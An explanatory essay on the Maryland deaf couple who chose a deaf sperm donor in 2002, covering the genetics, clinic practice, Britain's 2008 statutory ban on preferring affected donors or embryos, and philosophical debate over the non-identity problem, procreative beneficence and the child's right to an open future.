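# The Duchesneau–McCullough case: choosing a deaf sperm donor and the non-identity problem

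## What the couple did, and how clinics and the law treat such requests

Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a deaf couple in Maryland, chose a deaf man as their sperm donor because they hoped for a deaf child. The journalist Liza Mundy told their story in "A World of Their Own," published in the *Washington Post Magazine* on March 31, 2002, and newspapers in Britain and Australia picked it up within two weeks. The case is now a standard example in reproductive ethics. Philosophers use it to ask whether parents can wrong a child by a choice without which that child would never have existed, a puzzle known as the non-identity problem. Lawyers and doctors have argued over whether fertility clinics should help with such requests.

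### The case

Spriggs (2002), in *Lesbian couple create a child who is deaf like them*, summarized Mundy's article for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The couple first asked a sperm bank for a deaf donor, but the bank told them that deafness from birth was "precisely the sort of condition" that disqualifies a man from donating. They then asked a deaf friend with five generations of deafness in his family, and he agreed. By 2002 they had two children from this donor, a deaf daughter aged five and a baby son. The legal scholar Dorfman (2024) points out in *Selecting for Disability* that they used artificial insemination for both. No laboratory tested an embryo, so the parents had to wait for hearing tests after each birth to learn whether the child was deaf.

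The couple's reasons depend on a distinction, common in the literature, between being "deaf", which means not hearing, and being "Deaf", which means belonging to the signing community and sharing its culture. James Strachan, then head of Britain's Royal National Institute for Deaf People, told the journalist Natalie Valios that the country had 8.7 million deaf or hard of hearing people, most of them older people who were hard of hearing. Only an estimated 30,000 to 70,000 people used British Sign Language. Sign languages have their own grammar and do not translate speech word for word, so a Deaf person can reasonably claim to belong to a linguistic minority.

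Duchesneau and McCullough saw deafness as a cultural identity. They also believed that they would be better parents to a deaf child, whose feelings they could understand and guide more easily. They compared their hope to that of parents who want a girl. They told Mundy that a hearing baby would be "a blessing" and a deaf baby "a special blessing." According to Dorfman, they described the decision as personal, not as a political statement about Deaf culture.

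Their own schooling mattered too. Duchesneau grew up without sign language or other deaf people around her, and spoke of "numbing isolation" at school and of feeling flawed. McCullough had deaf parents and signed from childhood, but she attended a hearing high school, where she found that having an interpreter present ruined conversations with other teenagers. Both later went to Gallaudet, the university for deaf students in Washington, D.C. Duchesneau took sign lessons there and remembered it as the best time of her life, because people understood her.

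When the son was four months old, tests showed he was quite deaf, though less so than his sister, with some residual hearing in his right ear. A doctor suggested a hearing aid and advised the parents to act at once if they wanted to use that hearing, since an early start would help him with spoken English. They declined for the time being and said he could have an aid later if he wanted one.

The couple made two separate decisions, which much of the early commentary did not distinguish. They chose a donor before either child existed, and a different donor would have meant a different child. Later they declined a hearing aid for their son, who would have been the same boy with or without it. An argument against one decision may not apply to the other, and declining treatment raises its own questions about parents' duties regarding a child's future choices.

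Mundy's article is good evidence of what the couple did and the reasons they gave. But it covers only one family, so it cannot show how many deaf people want deaf children or act on the wish, and it ends in the son's first months, so it cannot show how his life went. Later accounts add little independent support, because nearly all of them go back to Mundy. Spriggs cites the *Post* for almost every fact about the family. Some details have also changed in the retelling. Dorfman says the parents learned whether their children were deaf at around two months, while Spriggs says the son was tested at four months.

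### First reactions

Spriggs found some sympathy for the couple in the press, but much more criticism. Critics complained that the couple had deliberately created a deaf child, that they had refused him a hearing aid, and that two women were raising him. Ken Connor, president of the conservative Family Research Council, combined the first and third complaints when he called it "incredibly selfish" to give a child a disability on top of what he saw as the disadvantages of a homosexual household. The third complaint has nothing to do with deafness, and philosophers have since mostly dropped it.

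Some of the sharpest criticism came from deaf organizations. Nancy Rarus, a staff member at the US National Association of the Deaf, said she could not understand "why anybody would want to bring a disabled child into the world." Fridae's *lesbian couple's deaf designer baby causes furore* (2002) quotes her at more length. She said it was not unusual for deaf people to want deaf children, but she found it hard to talk to her neighbors and wished she could walk up to a stranger and ask for information. She believed deaf people have fewer choices, and had argued the point many times within the deaf community. She was drawing on her own experience, and her remarks were not a formal position of the association.

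Strachan, who was born profoundly deaf to hearing parents, told Valios that it was "outrageously selfish" to ignore medical advice about the hearing aid, because an auditory cortex that gets no stimulation early in life cannot recover later. He thought most people could keep a cultural identity and still use the technology. Wendy McElroy, in Fox News' *Victims From Birth*, attacked both the choice of a deaf donor and the decision about the hearing aid, and argued that if deafness is a cultural choice, the child should make it.

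Other deaf people were more sympathetic. Zina Emmerson, a profoundly deaf mother with three deaf children, told an Australian newspaper that she would have let nature take its course but understood the couple, because it is so easy to communicate with your own children in your own language. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, was torn. She accepted that deaf children can have wonderful lives but thought it "a shame to set limits on a child's potential." Reporters chose whom to quote, so these comments show the range of opinion in April 2002 but not how common each view was.

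### How a deaf donor changes the odds

A deaf donor does not guarantee a deaf child. Dennis (2004) reported in the *Nature* feature *Deaf by design* that about one baby in 1,000 is born profoundly deaf and that about half of these cases have a genetic cause. Many genes can be responsible, and many of the variants are recessive, meaning that a child is deaf only if both parents pass on a variant in the same gene. This is why most children of deaf couples can hear.

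If a mother is deaf because she has two copies of a recessive variant in one gene, she always passes on one copy. Whether her child inherits this form of deafness then depends on which version of the gene the donor passes on.

| Donor's copies of the variant in that gene | Can the donor hear? | Chance of a deaf child |
|---|---|---|
| Two | No | 100% |
| One | Yes (he is a carrier) | 50% |
| None | Yes, or no if he is deaf through a different gene | 0% |

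A deaf donor still raises the chance of a deaf child, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one hearing man in 40 is a carrier. A hearing donor picked at random then gives a chance of 1/40 × 1/2, or 1 in 80. Suppose also that one deaf man in five is deaf through this particular gene, which is about the share of deaf children that Dennis gives for the most common one, connexin 26. A random deaf donor then gives a chance of at least 1 in 5. The chance rises from about 1% to about 20%, though a hearing child is still the most likely result. These figures are an illustration, not the known genetics of the Maryland family. The calculation is different for dominant forms of deafness, which require only one copy of the gene.

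The bottom row of the table describes a real couple, whom Dennis calls John and Karen. Both were deaf and badly wanted a deaf baby, but tests showed that their deafness came from recessive variants in different genes, so they were extremely unlikely to have a deaf child. Their genetic counselor remembered that they were "devastated," and they took two years to recover and start trying for a child.

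Choosing a donor shifts the odds before conception and needs no laboratory, whereas embryo selection takes place after fertilization. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilization (IVF), remove one or a few cells from each, test those cells for a known variant, and transfer an embryo with the result the parents want. Older papers call the test preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). Embryo selection gives near-certainty about a particular gene, but only among the embryos the two genetic parents can produce. It would not have helped John and Karen, whose embryos would all have been hearing carriers. Both methods affect which child is born, without altering a child who already exists.

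### What clinics do

The best-known figure on selection for disability comes from a survey of American fertility clinics by Baruch, Kaufman and Hudson (2008), *Genetic testing of embryos*. They approached 415 clinics and received 186 valid responses (45%). Of the clinics that offered IVF with PGD, 3% reported providing it to couples who wanted to select for a disability. Most clinics offered the test, so that is between three and six clinics.

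The figure counts clinics, so it does not give the number of couples, embryos transferred or children born. It covers disabilities in general and leaves out requests that clinics turned down, as well as people who, like Duchesneau and McCullough, found their own donor. Dorfman presents the 3% as the share of clinics that had met such a request, but the passage he quotes in support concerns a different 3%, the share of testing cycles carried out to avoid X-linked diseases. More than half of the clinics did not answer the survey, which is also nearly twenty years old. It supports little more than the conclusion that a few American clinics had helped with such requests by the mid-2000s.

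Dorfman looked for further evidence and found mostly expressions of interest and unconfirmed press stories. He infers that the practice is very rare, though he concedes that couples seldom make such decisions public. His inference is probably right.

American clinics are largely free to set their own policy. In *Transferring embryos with genetic anomalies detected in preimplantation testing* (2018), the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) found no specific American law on transferring such embryos. The committee strongly discourages doctors from transferring an embryo that would very probably lead to a life-threatening condition with severe and early debility. If the condition can be treated or managed, it accepts a decision either to transfer the embryo or to refuse, provided that a clinic that refuses does so consistently and without discriminating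 against the patient. The committee mentions deafness as one of the main conditions that parents seek to share with a child, but does not explicitly say which of these two categories it belongs to. As of 2024, Dorfman still found no explicit federal regulation of embryo testing, but he warned that recent court decisions on abortion and the legal status of embryos had given states more room to intervene.

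Professional opinion has varied by country. Dennis describes a survey that asked 2,906 geneticists in 36 countries whether they would perform a prenatal test for a deaf couple who wanted a deaf child and might abort a hearing fetus. None of the Norwegian respondents and only 1% of the French would do so, but more than a third were willing in the United States, Italy, Russia, Cuba and Israel. In the Australian state of Victoria, the regulator had allowed one couple to test embryos to avoid deafness, but told Dennis that it would refuse a couple who wanted a deaf child.

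### The British rule

Britain went further and restricted such choices by statute. Section 14(4) of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008) added conditions to section 13 of a 1990 Act, which sets the terms of clinics' treatment licenses. When choosing egg donors, sperm donors or embryos, a clinic must not prefer one known to have a genetic abnormality over one not known to have it, if the abnormality carries a significant risk of a serious disability, serious illness or other serious medical condition.

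Each part of that wording limits the rule. It is comparative, so a clinic may still transfer an affected embryo when it has no other suitable one. It applies only to what the clinic knows, and it does not require anyone to have embryos tested. It binds only license holders, so it does not cover people who arrange an insemination with a friend without using a clinic. The rule was meant to stop requests like the Maryland couple's first plan, which was to use a deaf donor from a sperm bank, but it might not cover their second plan, which was to use a deaf friend.

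Parliament did not define "serious," and a public dispute arose over whether deafness qualifies. Porter and Smith (2013) trace the dispute's origins in *Preventing the Selection of "Deaf Embryos"*. Before 2008 the licensing authority could decide whether to allow selection for deafness, though it had only ever licensed testing to screen conditions out. In 2005 a House of Commons committee concluded that creating a child with "reduced life opportunities" was not enough to justify regulation, and called for more debate. The Department of Health nevertheless announced a ban the following year, without explaining why. In the first version of the notes to the bill, officials wrote that people outside Britain had selected deaf donors in order to have a deaf child, and that the clause would prevent this.

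Porter and Smith think the remark most likely refers to Duchesneau and McCullough. Dorfman is more confident, and argues that Britain legislated in a moral panic over a single anecdote. The timing and wording make the link plausible, but the notes named nobody. The rarity of such cases is also not a sufficient objection to the law, since a legislature can have reasons to forbid something that few people do.

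In March 2008 Tomato Lichy and Paula Garfield, a deaf British couple, objected publicly that the bill would obstruct their efforts to have a deaf child. Murphy (2008) reported the story for BBC News in *Is it wrong to select a deaf embryo?* Deaf campaigners were already angry that the government had not consulted them. Progress Educational Trust's *Debating deafness and embryo selection* describes a public debate in Cardiff that April, where Steve Emery, a researcher and campaigner, said the clause would let hearing people have "hearing designer babies" but deny deaf people the equivalent. He would have preferred to forbid selection for either hearing or deafness. Ted Webb of the Department of Health replied that nobody would force patients to have tests and that deaf people could still have children through IVF.

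The campaigners got officials to remove the mention of deafness from the notes, but the clause itself did not change. In a 2008 letter, the department maintained that deafness was a serious genetic condition and that selecting for it was an inappropriate use of embryo testing. The final notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* mention only a "serious medical condition," for embryos and donors alike. Porter and Smith consider it extremely doubtful that a clinic could now argue that deafness falls outside the rule. The provision, section 14(4), remains in the Act, which the government's legislation site lists as up to date with changes in force on or before June 11, 2026.

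Ministers and peers said little about why the rule was needed. The only reasoning Porter and Smith found in the House of Lords debate came from Earl Howe, who called the idea of selecting for disability "repellent" because it ignored the future welfare of the child. At the Cardiff debate, the legal scholar Colin Gavaghan rejected this reasoning. He argued that it made no sense to say the child would be better off with hearing, because that child's only alternative was never to be born.

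## Was the child harmed? Non-identity and the duty to have the best child

Gavaghan's point at the Cardiff debate comes from a puzzle that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit noticed that many choices affect which people will exist as well as how well they will live, and that it is surprisingly hard to say whom such a choice wrongs. For Duchesneau and McCullough's choice of a donor, the argument goes like this:

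1. If the couple had used a different donor, their deaf child would never have existed. They would have had a different child.
2. The deaf child has a life worth living, meaning a life that is good on balance for the person who lives it.
3. A choice is worse for someone only if that person would have been better off without it. Someone with a life worth living would not have been better off never existing.
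4. So the choice of a deaf donor was not worse for the deaf child.
5. A choice is wrong only if it is worse for someone.
6. So the choice was not wrong, unless it was worse for somebody else.

Parfit summarized the idea behind step 5 as "what is bad must be bad for someone." He accepted the reasoning up to step 4, but he was sure that some choices of this kind are wrong, so he rejected step 5. Other philosophers keep step 5 and accept the conclusion.

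### Testing the steps

The first step holds because each person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* repeats Parfit's example of a woman who wonders who she would have been if her parents had married other people, to which he answered "no one." Even if the couple had conceived with the same donor a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child.

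Hardly anyone denies that a deaf child can have a life worth living. Williams (2017), in *Harms to "Others" and the Selection Against Disability View*, finds that very few people defend the claim that disabled people would be better off never existing, except in extremely severe or painful conditions. The philosopher Timothy Murphy (2009), in *Choosing disabilities and enhancements in children*, notes that deaf people choose their work, form relationships and pursue their own idea of a good life. But a life can be worth living despite a serious disadvantage, so someone can accept this premise and still think deafness is one.

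The third step depends on what "worse" means. In *Reasons and Reproduction*, McMahan and Savulescu (2023) illustrate this with the Zika epidemic of 2015–16, when Public Health England advised people returning from affected areas to wait three months before conceiving because the virus can cause serious cognitive impairment in a fetus. Suppose that a couple will have Dom, who is impaired but has a life worth living, if they conceive at once, and Hannah, who is not impaired, if they wait. Dom misses no better life by being born, and if the couple wait he never exists, so waiting is worse for nobody. Yet most people think the advice was right, which is why Parfit and many others doubt that every wrong choice must be worse for someone.

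Some philosophers say instead that parents can harm a child without making the child worse off. John Harris has argued that a disabled child comes into the world in a "harmed" condition. Bennett questions in what sense this is true of a deaf person who can expect a worthwhile life. Comparing that person with hearing people shows at most a disadvantage, not that the parents took anything away. Arguments that the choice violates the child's rights do not depend on this comparison.

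Another objection is that a worthwhile life is not enough to justify creating it. In a 2008 article that shares the title *Deaf by design* with Dennis's feature, the philosopher David Shaw imagines an immortal society that has children only to use them as slaves. After five years the children join the society as equals, and their lives are worth living overall. They would not exist without the practice, but it is still wrong. The example shows that parents cannot excuse everything they do by saying that the child would not otherwise exist. However, the slaveholders also mistreat people who already exist and whom they could set free, whereas no such person exists yet when a couple chooses a donor.

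Other people might have a complaint even if the deaf child does not. Williams considers possible harms to the parents, to other family members and to fellow citizens who share the costs of support. Shaw adds the couple's grandchildren, who may also be deaf. But those grandchildren would not have existed either if the couple had used another donor, so the non-identity problem applies to them too.

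### The duty to have the best child

Parfit replaced step 5 with an impersonal principle. He argued that when the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life than those who would have existed instead. This gives the Zika couple a reason to wait, although neither Dom nor Hannah could complain about the other choice.

Julian Savulescu applied similar reasoning to parents in his 2001 paper *Procreative Beneficence*. He argued that parents who can choose among several possible children should use what they know to pick the one whose life is likely to go best, or one of the best if there is a tie. The principle covers far more than disability. As Murphy points out, it implies that parents should also select for intelligence and memory if they could.

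In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) objects that Savulescu confuses reasons with obligations. Parents may have some reason to want the best for their children without having a duty to produce the best child possible. If the deaf couple had only a reason to prefer a hearing child, other reasons could outweigh it, but a duty would be much harder to outweigh.

Murphy also thinks Savulescu asks too much. He thinks parents only have to give a child reasonable prospects of a meaningful life, which a deaf child can have. He nevertheless concludes that parents should not choose deafness, because hearing a voice or a piece of music is good in itself and, he argues, no benefit of Deaf culture can supply that good. His test is whether deafness serves the child's "better interests." But that test works best for a child who could have been either deaf or hearing, and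 the parents could not have chosen a hearing version of this child. Murphy's point about music may show that a hearing child would have had something more, but it does not show that the deaf child lost it through the choice of donor.

In *Deaf lesbians, "designer disability" and the future of medicine* (*British Medical Journal*, October 2002), Savulescu held that parents have reason to select the child with the best prospects, but that they should be free to select a deaf child. These claims are consistent because parents can have good reason not to make a choice that no one may stop them from making. People are likewise free to neglect an old friend, even though they have good reason not to.

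The non-identity problem strengthens the case for letting parents choose. If a couple selects a deaf embryo, the child is not worse off, so the objection to their choice is impersonal. McMahan and Savulescu call this a "victimless wrong" and think the law should permit the choice even where it is morally wrong. Their conclusion will appeal most to people who think the law should mainly protect particular people from harm. The British Parliament, which restricted such choices in 2008, evidently wanted the law to do more than that. Häyry (2014) suggests in *Deaf embryos, morality, and the law* that reasonable people could disagree about whether selecting deaf children is moral and still agree on a law that permits it.

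### Selecting a deaf embryo and deafening a hearing one

If selecting a deaf child is acceptable because it harms nobody, is it also acceptable to make a hearing child deaf? Some critics see no moral difference between the two, so they condemn both. Häyry's 2004 paper, *There is a difference between selecting a deaf embryo and deafening a hearing child*, argues in response that people can consistently accept selection and condemn deafening an infant.

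McMahan and Savulescu compare embryo selection with gene editing, which changes the DNA of a single embryo. They imagine parents who edit a hearing embryo to introduce the same mutation that a deaf embryo already has, though they know of no case of this. For the sake of argument, they assume that deafness is normally a disadvantage. They also assume that the edit preserves identity, so the same person would exist with or without it. A tiny change in eye color would surely leave the same person, while a change of sex might not. They place deafness between these cases and admit that they have no general theory of identity to prove that the edit preserves it.

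McMahan and Savulescu then compare three views about our reasons to promote well-being. On the Comparative View, all such reasons are person-affecting, meaning that they are reasons to do what is better for a particular person or to avoid what is worse. On this view, editing an embryo to be deaf is wrong because the child could have heard, but selecting a deaf embryo is not wrong because the child had no other way to exist. McMahan and Savulescu reject the view because it also permits parents to create a child whose life is utterly miserable. Such a life is bad for the child, but the child would otherwise have had no life for it to be worse than.

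On the Impersonal View, only the goodness of the outcome matters, whether or not it is better for any particular person. Editing and selection are therefore equally wrong if they make the outcome worse by the same amount. McMahan and Savulescu find this implausible because it implies that selecting a deaf embryo is as bad as cutting a hearing infant's auditory nerves. They also object that the view can give us more reason to create a new happy person than to save someone's life, because a whole good life contains more well-being than what remains of an existing one.

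They favor a Two-Tier View, which counts both impersonal and person-affecting reasons but generally gives more weight to the person-affecting ones. On this view, there is some reason not to select a deaf embryo and a stronger reason not to edit a hearing embryo to be deaf. They conclude that the law should permit selecting the deaf embryo but forbid editing the hearing one.

Parfit had defended the opposite position, which he called the No-Difference View. He thought it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for a particular person or whether a less well-off person exists instead of someone else. His main example compared two medical programs. One tests pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and treats it. The other tests women before they conceive, and advises those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months. Each program would lead to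 1,000 more children a year without the disability. The first cures children who would exist anyway, while the second changes which children exist. Parfit judged the two equally worthwhile.

McMahan and Savulescu reply with another comparison. We could save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80, or we could create someone who will live to 80 instead of a different person who would live to 60. Both options add 20 years, but most people think there is a stronger reason to save the existing person. This is a good objection to treating the two options as always equal, but it is weaker evidence about embryos, because the 60-year-old, unlike an embryo, already has plans and people she loves.

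Critics have also questioned whether editing is better or worse for the child, because parents who could not edit an embryo might have discarded it, and the child would never have existed. McMahan and Savulescu answer that a child can still complain about a disadvantage that the parents could have avoided for that same child, whatever they would otherwise have done. This seems right when parents edit a hearing embryo to make the child deaf. They cannot excuse themselves by saying that they would otherwise have discarded the embryo.

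### An example with numbers

Invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Suppose one embryo would become a hearing child with a lifetime well-being of 80, and another would become a deaf child with 76, where any number above zero means a life worth living. Suppose also that editing the first embryo so that the child is deaf would reduce that child's well-being to 76. McMahan and Savulescu do not say how much more person-affecting reasons should count, so their double weight in the table is an assumption.

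| View | Selecting the deaf embryo | Editing the hearing embryo to be deaf |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | No objection, as nobody is worse off | Objection of 4, as the child loses 4 |
| Impersonal | Objection of 4 | Objection of 4 |
| Two-Tier | Objection of 4 | Objection of 8 |

The No-Difference View gives the same result as the Impersonal View in this case. Procreative beneficence, a principle about selecting which child to have, favors the hearing child by 4 points.

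Choosing a donor is less precise than choosing an embryo. Shaw puts the chance that the Maryland couple's donor would give them a deaf child at 50%, so the expected well-being is 78, halfway between 76 and 80. With a hearing donor, it would be close to 80. The impersonal objection to the deaf donor therefore rests on a difference of only about 2 points.

Now suppose that the couple were right to think they would be better parents to a deaf child. Because they share the child's first language and understand what the child is going through, the deaf child's figure rises to 82, while a hearing child's stays at 80. Under procreative beneficence, they should now select the deaf embryo, because a hearing child would have worse prospects. So whether the principle favors a hearing child depends entirely on how well each child's life is likely to go, not on deafness as such.

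The comparison has to be between a deaf child and a hearing child of the same parents. A hearing child of this couple would also grow up with sign language, so the average hearing child is the wrong comparison. For hearing parents who do not sign, the deaf child's figure might be well below 80.

The result for editing is odder still, because if deafness would raise the hearing child's well-being from 80 to 82, editing the embryo to be deaf would be better for that child. On the Two-Tier View, the parents would then have a stronger reason to edit than to select. Many people would still object to deafening the embryo, so their objection is not only about how well the child's life goes. They may be thinking of the options the child would lose.

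Thought experiments like these can show what a principle implies and whether someone's judgments are consistent. They cannot establish whether the true figure for a deaf child is 76 or 82, which depends on evidence about how deaf people's lives go. They also settle little when people react to them differently. Parfit's medical programs and McMahan and Savulescu's 60-year-old are both carefully designed, but they support opposite conclusions.

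### Harm to "their child," whoever that is

Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, tries to show that there is a victim after all. The phrase "their child" can refer to a specific individual (the *de re* reading) or to whoever turns out to be the couple's child (the *de dicto* reading). In Räsänen's example, a woman selects a blind embryo over a sighted one. No specific child is worse off, but "her child" is worse off on the *de dicto* reading, because the child she has is worse off than the child she would have had. In the numerical example, "their child" would have 76 instead of 80.

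The idea comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare, who imagined a safety officer named Tess. Tess makes people wear seat belts, which makes injuries in car accidents less severe. But fastening a belt takes a few seconds, which changes when people are on the road and therefore who has an accident. Most of last year's victims would not have had an accident without her rule. Tess has still done her job well, because her job was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be.

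David Boonin, who accepts the conclusion of the non-identity argument, replies that Tess's job is to reduce the harm that accidents do, and that she would not be doing it well if she merely redirected accidents toward people who were fitter to begin with. Selecting a sighted embryo looks more like redirecting accidents than reducing harm, since it changes which child is born.

Räsänen answers with a case about contaminated water. An inspector can send it to a rich district, where those who fall ill will drop from a health score of 100 to 90, or to a poor one, where they will drop from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks she should send it to the rich district, although the loss per person is greater, because the victims will end up healthier. Many readers will agree with the choice, but perhaps because the people in the poor district are already badly off and it seems unfair to burden them further.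 That reason does not apply to possible children, who do not yet exist and so are neither badly off nor treated unfairly if they are never conceived.

Boonin also points out that a new doctor with too many applicants should not pick the healthiest ones so that "my patients" will be as healthy as possible. Räsänen responds that doctors confer benefits, while the water inspector prevents harm, and that in procreation we care more about avoiding harm. But whether creating a deaf or blind child with a good life counts as harm is the point in dispute. The argument gives a natural description of what worries people about the choice, but it does not show that this description has moral force when every actual child has a life worth living and no better alternative.

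Räsänen accepts that a parent who buys a cheaper, less comfortable but equally safe car seat does nothing seriously wrong, even though the child misses out on a small benefit. Whether choosing a deaf child is similar depends on how large a disadvantage deafness is.

### Ordinary reproduction and the parents' own point of view

If we blame parents because they could have had a better-off child, the blame extends far beyond deaf couples. Melissa Seymour Fahmy argued in *On the Supposed Moral Harm of Selecting for Deafness* (2011) that we cannot treat the deaf case in isolation, because any account of what is wrong with it also affects how we judge other reproduction, including conception without medical help. A couple who conceive before they have enough money, or who skip genetic tests, may also have a child with worse prospects than another child they could have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia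 of Philosophy raises the question of whether your own parents did wrong by having a child with each other when a different partner might have had better genes.

Defenders of procreative beneficence can reply that most couples have strong reasons to have a child with each other, and that testing embryos is expensive and burdensome. Duchesneau and McCullough needed a donor anyway, so they could have chosen a hearing donor without giving up a relationship or undergoing extra treatment. This reply has some force, but it makes the criticism depend on how a couple reproduces. A deaf woman who has a child with her deaf husband may escape blame even if her child is just as likely to be deaf. Fahmy's point means that critics must either criticize many other parents too or explain why deliberate selection is different, though it does not prove that selecting for deafness is right.

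In *Benefit, Disability and the Non-Identity Problem* (2005), Hallvard Lillehammer argued that parents choose from their own perspective, not as impartial judges, and that this couple reasonably wanted children who would flourish in their own community. Shaw replies that a hearing child can also learn to sign and join that community, so the wish to share it does not by itself require a deaf child. This is a strong reply about membership, but it does not address the couple's belief that they would understand a deaf child better. Shaw also insists that deafness is a harm parents must avoid, but he does not explain how the choice harmed a child who could not otherwise have existed. Rosalind McDougall's work on parental virtue avoids that difficulty by asking whether a good parent would make the choice, which does not depend on whether the child was harmed. However, people can disagree about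 the answer, because the same choice can be seen as a failure to want the widest prospects for a child or as a wish to give the child a language and a family in which communication is easy.

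## Does choosing deafness violate the child's right to an open future?

Many critics of Duchesneau and McCullough worry more about how many choices a deaf child will have as an adult than about how happy the child will be. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote the standard statement of this concern in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*.

### Rights held in trust

Feinberg used the term "rights-in-trust" for adult rights that can be violated while the person who holds them is still too young to use them. A five-year-old girl cannot exercise a right to have children, but a surgeon who sterilizes her without medical need violates that right, because she will grow up to find the decision already made for her. Adults look after these rights until the child is old enough to take them over.

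He also discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after eighth grade. The Amish are a religious farming community that avoids much modern technology. Feinberg worried that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life closes off the others before the child can compare them. For example, someone who leaves school at 14 to work on a farm will find it hard to become a doctor.

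Deafness is physical and usually permanent, like sterilization, but how much it narrows a person's life is a matter of degree, as with poor schooling. Every upbringing narrows a child's options, and parents who raise a child in one town and one religion have not violated the child's rights. So the right to an open future cannot be a right to every possible option, and anyone who applies it has to say how much narrowing is too much.

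The bioethicist Dena Davis applied Feinberg's idea to deafness in 1997, five years before the Maryland story, and returned to it in her 2001 book *Genetic Dilemmas*. Genetic counselors are taught to respect their clients' wishes, and Davis asked whether they should help deaf couples who want a deaf child. She thought the parents' autonomy conflicted with the child's future autonomy. If deafness is a disability, she argued, it narrows the child's choice of career, marriage partner and culture. If it is a culture, the child will have very little chance of leaving it. Either way, she concluded, deliberately creating a deaf child is a moral harm, and "no genetic counseling team should acquiesce to it."

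Levy judged the parents more gently in *Deafness, culture, and choice*, a 2002 response to the Maryland case. He accepted that the only wrong they could have done was to limit their children's future choices. He also pointed out that nobody can choose without some values and expectations, which a child gets from an upbringing she did not choose. So he saw no precise boundary between shaping a child and closing off too many of her choices, and thought we can only judge case by case.

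In this case he judged deafness to be a real but not especially severe limitation. Discrimination causes many of the disadvantages, and captions, interpreters and email remove others. But he expected that deaf people would always miss some of the conversation around them and have a narrower range of jobs.

Deaf activists reply that Deaf culture makes up for such losses. Levy answers that children of deaf parents get that culture anyway. Any baby who regularly sees sign language, deaf or hearing, will learn it as a first language. A hearing child of deaf parents can therefore belong to two cultures, like a child of immigrants, and has what Levy calls a "maximally open future." He thought the couple had made a mistake, but an understandable one given their own isolation as children, and that they deserved compassion rather than condemnation.

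### Options the child could never have had

Levy compares a deaf child with a hearing child, but the non-identity problem applies to options as well as well-being. As Fahmy argued in 2011, choosing a deaf donor closed no option that this child could otherwise have had. The philosopher Teresa Blankmeyer Burke has asked defenders of the argument to explain why a truncated future is worse than none.

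Sterilization differs from choosing a deaf donor because it takes an ability away from the child. The girl in Feinberg's example could have had children if the surgeon had left her alone.

Feinberg's followers can answer that an act can violate someone's right without leaving them worse off, as the philosopher James Woodward argued in a 1986 paper on the non-identity problem. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but it still violated his right to equal treatment.

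The example shows that a right is not just a claim to be made better off. But the airline could have sold the man a ticket, whereas nobody could have given this deaf child the options of a child born hearing. Woodward must therefore also claim that it can be wrong to create a person whose rights you know nobody will be able to respect. This claim has some plausibility, because it is wrong to make a promise you know you cannot keep, even though you cannot be blamed for later failing to do the impossible.

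Parfit answered arguments of this kind by pointing out that people can waive their rights. If the deaf child grows up, learns how she came to exist, and is glad to be alive, she can give up any complaint against her parents. This answer fits Feinberg's theory well, because the right was being kept for the adult she has become.

However, the waiver comes about twenty years after the choice, and the parents cannot be sure of getting it. Someone can be glad to exist and still refuse to waive her right. Her complaint would be odd, though, because her parents could have respected that right only by never having her. The sterilized girl might also forgive the surgeon one day, but the surgeon could have respected her right without depriving her of anything.

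Davis can keep her conclusion only if she takes Woodward's further step and holds that every child has a right to the options that hearing provides, and that it is wrong to create a child who cannot have them. Two people who are deaf through recessive variants in the same gene would then also have to avoid conceiving together, because all their children would be deaf. Few critics of Duchesneau and McCullough would accept that. Davis could reply that it is worse to aim at deafness than to accept it. But a child's right to certain options cannot depend on why the child lacks them, so she would be criticizing the parents' motives rather than defending the child's rights.

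A weaker principle is easier to defend. Perhaps every child has a right to a decent range of options, and people should not create a child who will lack one. This seems plausible for the most severe conditions, but it counts against choosing deafness only if deaf people also lack a decent range of options.

### How much does deafness narrow a life?

Schroeder, in *Wellbeing, Opportunity, and Selecting for Disability*, argues that nobody has shown that choosing deafness violates the child's right to an open future. He sets the non-identity problem aside, partly because someone may solve it, and asks how bad deafness would be if we could compare the deaf child with a hearing version of the same child.

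He starts from what he calls the Not-Very-Bad Thesis, which holds that in a just and tolerant society, lifelong disabilities like deafness would on average reduce well-being by a small or moderate amount at most. He keeps the claim modest, allowing that deafness involves real losses and that it makes sense to avoid it.

Schroeder argues that if the thesis is true, a loss of well-being is not enough to make the choice wrong, because parents do not have to maximize their children's well-being. They may go to the movies once a week even if their children would be slightly better off with them at home. They may take a job with night shifts or move to another city. Deaf parents who want a closer bond with their child, or to bring the child into a community they value, have at least as good a reason to accept a small loss.

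In his view, parents should above all help their children become adults who can run their own lives, with enough good options to choose from. Opportunity therefore matters more than well-being here, which can count for or against the parents. Even if a deaf child of deaf parents would be happier than a hearing one, the choice could still be wrong if it left the child with too few options.

Schroeder thinks critics have judged too quickly how deafness affects a child's options. One philosopher claimed that deaf people cannot drive, fly planes, serve in the armed forces or enjoy music, and that their participation in sports is limited. According to Schroeder, every item on the list is wrong. A deaf person is unlikely to become an opera singer or a sound editor, but can be a lawyer, chemist, chef or electrician. Deafness may also open some options, such as work in noisy places.

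It is also hard to say when one set of options is better than another. Counting them is not enough, because quality and variety matter too. A child who could become a baseball player, a jazz musician, a lawyer or a scientist has a better set than one who could play four different positions in baseball. Schroeder finds two methods of comparison in the literature:

- **Ask which set the child will prefer as an adult.** The trouble is that upbringing shapes preferences. Critics often assume that deaf children will wish they could hear, but he finds that they offer no survey evidence for this. The relevant evidence would come from deaf people with deaf parents.
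- **Check whether the child will have good options in each main area of human life.** The result then depends on how we draw the areas. If music is an area of its own, deafness may leave a gap. If the area is art, a deaf person has painting, dance, sculpture and poetry.

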